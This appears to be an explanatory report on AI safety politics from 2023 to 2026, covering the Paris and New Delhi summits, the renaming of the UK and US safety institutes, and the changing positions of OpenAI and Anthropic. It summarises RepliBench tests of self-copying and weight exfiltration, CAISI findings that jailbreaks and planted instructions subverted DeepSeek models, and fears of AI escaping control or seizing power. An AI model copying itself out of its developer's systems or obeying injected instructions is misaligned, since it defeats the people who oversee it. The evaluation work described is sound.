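President Emmanuel Macron and Vice President JD Vance largely agreed on investment at the Paris summit. Macron wanted to promote an optimistic vision based on innovation, investment, sustainability and inclusion, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance attends AI Action Summit*, and Vance endorsed his emphasis on opportunity. Macron announced about €109 billion in planned AI investment in France. He advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill", and said Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world. But he also argued that AI needed trust and common rules.

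Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was still open. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. She defended the EU's AI Act, which places binding duties on developers, by saying that AI must be safe and that people must be able to trust it, but she also promised to cut red tape. The headline of Adamson and Madhani's *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune, makes the promise to cut red tape look like Vance's. That week the Commission also announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

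Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, came closest to the earlier focus on safety. He called for global standards to address risks and build trust, and mentioned cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but answered that only humans hold the key to their shared future, without proposing anything to ensure this. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries to safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025).

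The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the future of the technology. The leaders did disagree over regulation, since the EU had a binding law and Vance was attacking European rules. They differed much less over catastrophic risk, which none of them made a main theme. Leaders generally turned towards growth, but only the Americans openly attacked safety as a subject.

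### Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign?

Explaining why Britain had not signed, a government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the declaration but felt the text did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or do enough to address the harder questions AI raises for national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. When reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American reasons.

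The White House does not seem to have issued a comparable explanation, so Vance's speech is the nearest thing to one. He said that America wanted international rules that foster the creation of AI "rather than strangles it", and that it "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. Britain objected that the statement was too vague about governance and security, while the American objection, judging by the speech, was to rules that would hold the industry back.

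Not everyone believed the British account. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. A Labour member of Parliament told the Guardian that Britain had little strategic room except to follow the United States. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the refusal could damage Britain's credibility on safe AI. But the government renamed the UK AISI three days after the summit, which fits the emphasis on national security in its explanation.

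Vance's supporters and critics agreed that he had broken with the earlier summits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), Nover stressed that Vance had placed innovation above both regulation and international accords.

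Many researchers criticised the summit as a whole. Bengio said that the time scale of AI's major risks required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Amodei also called it a missed opportunity in a statement published on the day of Vance's speech. He wanted the next summit to focus on three subjects: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and its effects on the economy. He included misuse by non-state groups and the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems among the risks, though he grouped both as security risks. He noted that companies had published safety plans after Seoul, and wrote that governments should enforce openness about those plans and support outside testing.

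Amodei, who had helped popularise the hybrid message of racing and safety, was still making it in Paris. His statement still put the lead first, but it was more explicit about safety than the entente passage he had published four months before. Governments that heard only the race half after this could not claim that the safety half had been left out.

### New Delhi

The next summit did not take up his agenda. The New Delhi declaration, as reproduced in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026), has seven pillars and a common theme of sharing the benefits of AI. In the pillar called "Secure and Trusted AI", where catastrophic risk might have been addressed, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also noted a voluntary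 collection of testing tools and good practice, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

This time the United States endorsed the summit declaration, as did China, Russia and Britain, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported an initial count of 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave a total of 91. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

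| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Signatories at first count | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as evading human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
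| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned in the security pillar | Not mentioned in the security pillar | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Park text, the starkest warning of the four in the table, which suggests that a text can raise frightening subjects and still attract many signatures. The number of signatures also depends on how many countries are invited. The later hosts invited many more, and most of those have no frontier developers and more immediate reasons to care about access to computing power.

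The New Delhi endorsements also help clarify the refusals in Paris. The United States could endorse a declaration built on voluntary measures and respect for national sovereignty without accepting outside rules for its companies. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for refusing in 2025. It had found the Paris statement too weak on national security, but the security pillar it endorsed a year later does not mention national security.

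## What changed at the UK and US safety institutes when their names changed?

A testing body is better evidence than a declaration of what a government is prepared to do, because it needs staff, money and companies willing to hand over their models. Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. Both institutes went on testing frontier models, and the British one went on studying loss of control. The American institute changed most in 2026, without another change of name, when the White House removed a new director after four days and officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments.

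### Kyle's claim that the work would not change

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted him as saying "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", but it also described two changes. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

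Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described a wider remit under Sunak, who had also asked the institute to look at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

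In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on the responsible adoption of AI. But the challenge supports new tools for reducing bias, which is different from examining frontier models for it. So the institute did lose bias as a subject, though it was probably never the main one.

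Bias is not one of the six safety items, and what happened to loss of control matters more for the safety half of the hybrid message. The press release gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study, all of which require a human culprit. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok", a fair reading of what the government had published by then.

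Kyle went further in his letter and his statement to Parliament. Both cited the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that the Paris signatories had left out, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that Britain must not ignore this. In the statement to Parliament, he also called on the democratic world to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". The statement therefore contained both halves of the hybrid message, even though the minister had just removed "safety" from the institute's name.

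### What the British institute did afterwards

The institute's later work supports what Kyle said about loss of control. In April 2025, two months after his announcement, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself without permission. The tasks cover steps such as obtaining computing power, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing a copy on another machine and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at a task at least once in ten attempts. Self-copying of this kind doesn't require a human attacker, and the ministers in Seoul had named it as a danger a year earlier.

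In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. It began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the project's first 60 grants. The institute's earlier programme of outside grants had £8.5 million, so the sums grew after the renaming. The new money also went to a subject much closer to loss of control. Some of it came from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the public share counts towards the third safety item.

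The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered loss of control as well. It reported that the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though under simplified conditions. The institute also kept up some research on society. That same December, the journal *Science* published a study by its researchers and others, with nearly 77,000 British participants, on how far chatbots could change people's political opinions. Meyer had thought the institute was giving up work on the manipulation of opinion, among other subjects.

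In 2026, companies still voluntarily let the institute examine their strongest models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its models Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by its American counterpart.

The UK institute's leadership moved closer to the security services in September 2025, when the government appointed Adam Beaumont interim director. He was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. But the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than the American body had in Washington.

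On this evidence, Kyle's claim was wrong about bias and largely right about loss of control. The publications don't establish how staff divided their time, and the criminal misuse team may have taken people who would otherwise have worked on something else. But the institute raised tens of millions of pounds for alignment research, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were quietly abandoning loss of control.

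### What Lutnick asked the American body to do

The US institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, five days before the official announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, the administration had not taken its staff to the Paris summit, and it had narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team. In March its parent agency, NIST, had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the instructions for the institute's outside research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

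On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which of the institute's actions he meant. The US AISI had no power to regulate, and Trump had already revoked the reporting duty that Biden had imposed under a defence law. Lutnick also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", so he did not object to national security as a reason for testing.

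Many of the tasks he listed would have been familiar to the institute's staff. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, write guidelines, and develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. It would stay inside NIST and remain the industry's main point of contact in the government.

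Lutnick gave CAISI a narrower focus, on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had listed the same dangers plus "system autonomy". The words "such as" leave room for loss of control, but "demonstrable" puts it at a disadvantage, because the worst fears about it concern models that do not exist yet. Testers can already show that a model helps someone break into a computer. Tests like RepliBench partly address this problem by measuring the separate abilities a model would need to escape control.

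Lutnick asked CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets someone who knows about it take control of a system or change how it behaves. Checking foreign models for backdoors is sensible, but people who fear loss of control worry about covert behaviour that developers never intended, which could also arise in an American company's models.

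He also gave CAISI jobs that served the race half of the message. It was to assess adversaries' models and the state of international competition, protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick gave no purpose for leading on standards beyond dominance, whereas Biden had wanted American leadership partly to spread safety principles.

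### A new name for the international network

The two institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in San Diego in early December 2025, and on 9 December the British government announced the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

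By then neither of the network's two best-known members called itself a safety institute, so the old name no longer fitted. Governments with different views of AI risk could also keep working together under the new name, since they could all want accurate tests. The United States, which had rejected the Paris declaration that February, hosted the San Diego meeting.

In February 2026, the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Americans said they took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". British ministers had talked about trust and wider adoption. Neither side mentioned catastrophic risk in its explanation, although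 shared methods would help anyone who wanted to measure it. For the fifth safety item, cooperation survived as a joint project on measurement, without an agreement on what governments should do if a test went badly.

### More testing at CAISI

CAISI's access to models grew after the renaming. The US AISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

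The developers often supplied models with weaker safeguards or none. This makes tests more informative, because a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still be able to, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. The agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities. CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

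CAISI's best-known public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance and security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST.

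These are real safety findings, since a model that helps criminals is dangerous wherever it comes from. They are also useful in a race because they give customers a reason to choose American models. CAISI worked with American companies too, and in September 2025 it described security flaws it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find. Still, a government that publishes much more about its rival's models than about its own companies' models leaves the public poorly informed about the most capable systems.

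### Dismissal and silence in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and the White House forced him out after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen safeguards on military uses of its models. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became CAISI's acting director.

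In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the administration put a new executive order on AI into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. Testing continued inside the government. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down the notice of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

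Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, partly because Anthropic's Mythos had turned out to be able to carry out cyberattacks. Other officials saw the order to CAISI as an attempt to gain control of the process. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, feared that overzealous testing would slow the industry down, whoever ran it. OpenAI argued that CAISI should keep its power.

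Publication did not stop entirely after the order. CAISI's website later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so at least one assessment may have appeared after the order. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models usually answered even when they had recognised the possible harm. Neither publication is an official account of how an American frontier model behaves, since the first concerns a Chinese model and the second came from a company.

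### CAISSI and the White House

The second renaming came in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named NIST laboratory. Despite its new name, the centre has no new task concerning AI much smarter than people, and its focus is still on "demonstrable risks".

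On 8 November, it emerged that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report based on two unnamed former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, so its effect on the centre's findings is unknown.

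The centre lacked money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counted roughly $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that the centre was spreading over two years. It put British funding at almost six times as much. The two estimates imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and almost $90 million.

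The renaming did not cause CAISI's shortage of resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress had given it the same $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years. But that sum now had to cover agreements with five large developers instead of two, and the work on Chinese models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who five months earlier in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, told a House committee that CAISI could certainly benefit from more resources. A bill before Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

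| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mission before | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Test models and develop guidance for safe AI |
| Mission after | Study "serious AI risks with security implications" | Test for national security risks, support innovation, secure US dominance in standards |
| Subjects removed | Bias and freedom of speech | System autonomy no longer listed |
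| Subjects added | Criminal misuse | Adversaries' models and the state of competition |
| Budget | About $80–90 million a year in 2026 | $10 million a year before and after, plus a loan in 2026 |
| Leadership | Interim director from the intelligence services | Two directors gone in 2026, then an acting one |
| Access to models | Voluntary before and after | Voluntary; from two large developers to five |
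| Published work | Continues, including on loss of control | Mostly halted since June 2026 |

### Did "security" protect the work or narrow it?

Some supporters of AI safety welcomed the American change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On this view, the testing survived because officials who disliked the word "safety" could still accept a body that looked for cyber and biological threats. The steady budget, the 40 evaluations and the new agreements fit this explanation. So does the fact that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher well known for his alignment work, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026.

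Nobody can know what would have happened if the institutes had kept their names. The draft that Axios described still had "Safety" in the title only days before the announcement, which suggests that at least some officials could have accepted the word. Support from both parties in Congress and from the companies may have helped the US institute more than its new name did. The argument that renaming helped is even weaker in Britain, because Labour had come to power promising to regulate frontier AI and was not hostile to the institute. The new name might have made it easier to work with Washington, and Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump, but Kyle gave no such reason.

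The opposite view is that the new names reflected a narrower purpose. Carvao (2025) described the American change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's list supports him on competitiveness but less on long-term risk, since most of the testing tasks remained. On the British change, Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, warned instead that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under the banner of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry. Kyle had announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to use its models in public services.

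National security, which had given Trump's officials a reason to keep testing models in 2025, also gave them a reason to withhold the findings in 2026. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order to stop publishing is the best evidence for his claim.

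The British case shows that a security focus does not have to keep an institute's findings from the public. The UK institute had "security" in its name, an intelligence veteran in charge and close links with the cyber agency, and its findings still appeared in the companies' own documents. The two countries differed in how much the people in charge wanted the public to know. The security argument probably helped the American testing survive, but it also made the US centre easier to silence. Whether testing for loss of control survived is uncertain, because the centre may be doing it without saying so.

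### What a name is evidence of

A name shows what message a government repeats, which is only one side of drift. Lutnick and Kyle chose names that showed their audiences which part of the work they were proud of. Their announcements did more than rename the institutes. Kyle's made one cut, to work on bias, and Lutnick's gave instructions about foreign regulation and standards.

The names were a poor guide to the testing itself. The British institute began funding alignment research on a larger scale shortly after its 2025 name change, which had suggested that it would give up work on loss of control. The American body soon gained access to more developers after its own change that June, which had suggested that it would shrink. The name then stayed the same through the dismissal in April 2026 and the silence from June, so it gave no warning of either. "Super Intelligence" is the most misleading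 name, because it suggests that the government had begun preparing for the most extreme risks when officials had hardly altered the list of tasks.

Budgets, directors and published findings are better evidence of what changed, but in the United States they became harder to examine. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why CAISI's reports had stopped. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department as a whole had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). In September the administration had reached an agreement with a non-profit that sued for key documents on its voluntary testing framework, but in November the White House cyber office declined to hand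 them over, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

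## Did the companies drop the safety half before governments did?

OpenAI stopped asking for binding rules before the US government opposed them. Anthropic kept asking for government testing, and did not give up its own promise to pause until February 2026, a year after Vance spoke in Paris. By September 2026 the heads of both companies wanted slower development and Trump was refusing it. The order matters because the companies might have changed their message first, and officials might then have repeated it faithfully.

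### OpenAI from 2023 to 2024

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. Six days later he published *Governance of superintelligence* with two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most capable models improve each year, backed by a new international body. OpenAI's leaders had therefore suggested a version of the sixth safety item, readiness to slow down, a year before Aschenbrenner wrote his essays.

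In his Washington Post article of July 2024, Altman mentioned neither the licences nor the speed limit. A short article has to leave things out, but the following month OpenAI also opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September.

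A company can consistently support federal licensing and oppose a Californian substitute, but none of the three federal bills OpenAI endorsed that summer would have required licences. The bill most concerned with safety would have given a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which companies worked with voluntarily.

### Two letters to the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI a week later.

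OpenAI (2025) opened its reply with a line from Trump's January order on American dominance in AI, and quoted Vance's Paris speech with approval. It wanted to protect people's access to AGI from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". It proposed that companies share knowledge and access with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for easier access to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. It gave SB 1047 as an example of such a law. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that they helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

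OpenAI still supported testing. It suggested "reimagining" the US AISI as the industry's single point of contact with the government, with testing at secure federal sites and common standards for measuring national security risks. Companies could choose whether to take part.

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the institute and give the government its own evaluators and classified computing facilities. In support, it warned that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten days earlier, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic also wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Anthropic was therefore still asking for a binding duty, although the condition made the request cautious.

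Anthropic was also the more hawkish company on China. It wanted to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to require countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the ban on advanced chips for China, but it saw the rest of the world as a market and asked the government to remove limits on how much computing power friendly countries could buy.

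| | OpenAI, 13 March 2025 | Anthropic, 6 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Race half:** chips | Keep strict controls on China; loosen them for friendly countries | Tighten controls and pay for more enforcement |
| **Race half:** energy and industry | Tax credits, loans, faster permits, priority orders for turbines, freedom to train on copyrighted work | 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027; faster permits |
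| **Race half:** protection from theft | Threat intelligence for companies; security rules for data centres abroad | Much stronger security at laboratories; intelligence sharing |
| Admitting possible loss of control | No | Barely: a study of security requirements for "sufficient control" over highly agentic models |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary testing, with no mention of timing | Systematic testing of powerful models, with no fixed timing |
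| Public money for safety research | No | Staff and computing for government tests; nothing for alignment research |
| Binding duties on developers | No; relief from state laws | Required tests if evidence of critical risk appears |
| International coordination | A compact with allies on infrastructure and its security | Agreements against chip smuggling; shared intelligence on rivals |
| Readiness to slow down | No | No |

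Anthropic said oddly little about loss of control in its letter to the White House, given that Amodei had listed "autonomous risks" in his Paris statement on 11 February, less than a month earlier. The letter was about weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Its one reference to controlling "agentic" models (those that act on their own over many steps) is the last item in a list about security at laboratories. When an automated account reposted Anthropic's announcement of its proposals on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that things could go wrong without anyone intending harm. Preventing that, the commenter wrote, would mean changing what companies build, as well as testing it afterwards.

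Anthropic may have tailored its writing to policymakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that anything other than a hands-off approach made sense, so safety advocates had asked for what seemed possible, such as transparency laws and export controls. He also wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

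Anthropic also lowered its demands, though less than OpenAI did. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and compared the models to cars and aeroplanes.

Over the same period Amodei pressed harder for export controls on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company's R1 model alarmed investors, he argued that well-enforced controls could leave the United States and its allies as the only countries with the most powerful AI, at least for a time. He added that AI systems would then help build better ones, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

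### How Altman explained his change of mind

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed European system in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, but the agency he had proposed in 2023 would also have approved developers in advance. He now wanted sensible regulation that did not slow the country down.

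He had given his reasons a month earlier at the TED conference. He said he had learned more about how government works and no longer thought a licensing agency was quite the right proposal. He still believed that very advanced models needed external safety testing, but thought the companies might set up the framework themselves.

OpenAI also had much more to lose from delay than in 2023. In October 2025 it told the same White House office that its Stargate project had nearly seven gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, with over $400 billion of investment over the next three years. Altman didn't give this as a reason, but waiting for a licence would be expensive for a company with those commitments.

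### Investors who never wanted the safety half

Officials who wanted a race without the precautions could adopt the message of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz without editing it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, a year before the three texts of 2024, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", since AI is code that people own and control. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win, and wanted companies and governments to drive Western AI to global dominance. He accepted that criminals would misuse AI, but thought existing laws and AI-based defences could deal with them. The firm also had a connection to the White House through Sriram Krishnan, a former partner who became a senior adviser on AI there.

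In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It started with commitments of more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wanted a single national framework instead of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety and transparency law for frontier developers. Brockman gave in his own name, so his donation doesn't represent OpenAI's policy, but the campaign he helped fund took the same side as the company's letter.

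Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million on 12 February 2026 to Public First Action, a group co-led by Brad Carson that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and export controls. Opponents of state regulation had about six times as much, on those early figures. Anthropic had also opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei recalling that he had "publicly fought against" the attempt because it offered no federal law in return.

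### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Twelve days after that donation, Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

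Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It also blamed politics, writing that policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth while talk of safety had made little progress in Washington. If that explanation is sincere, the government influenced the company in this case.

The new policy is close to the third step of the hybrid message, that a developer needs a comfortable lead before it can take precautions. But a developer may never have that lead. A company with a close American rival, the case Aschenbrenner had warned about, could comply fully with version 3.0 without ever having to stop.

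Anthropic had not lost interest in the safety half. A month earlier, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei had published a 19,000-word essay arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He included AI seizing power among the dangers. But Anthropic was no longer willing to be careful alone. That is a serious loss, because if companies will only stop together, somebody has to make them stop.

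### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It began with 1,171 signatures and passed 1,300 within days. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

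The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. They wanted mechanisms for slowing automated research but had not agreed on when to use them. One Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

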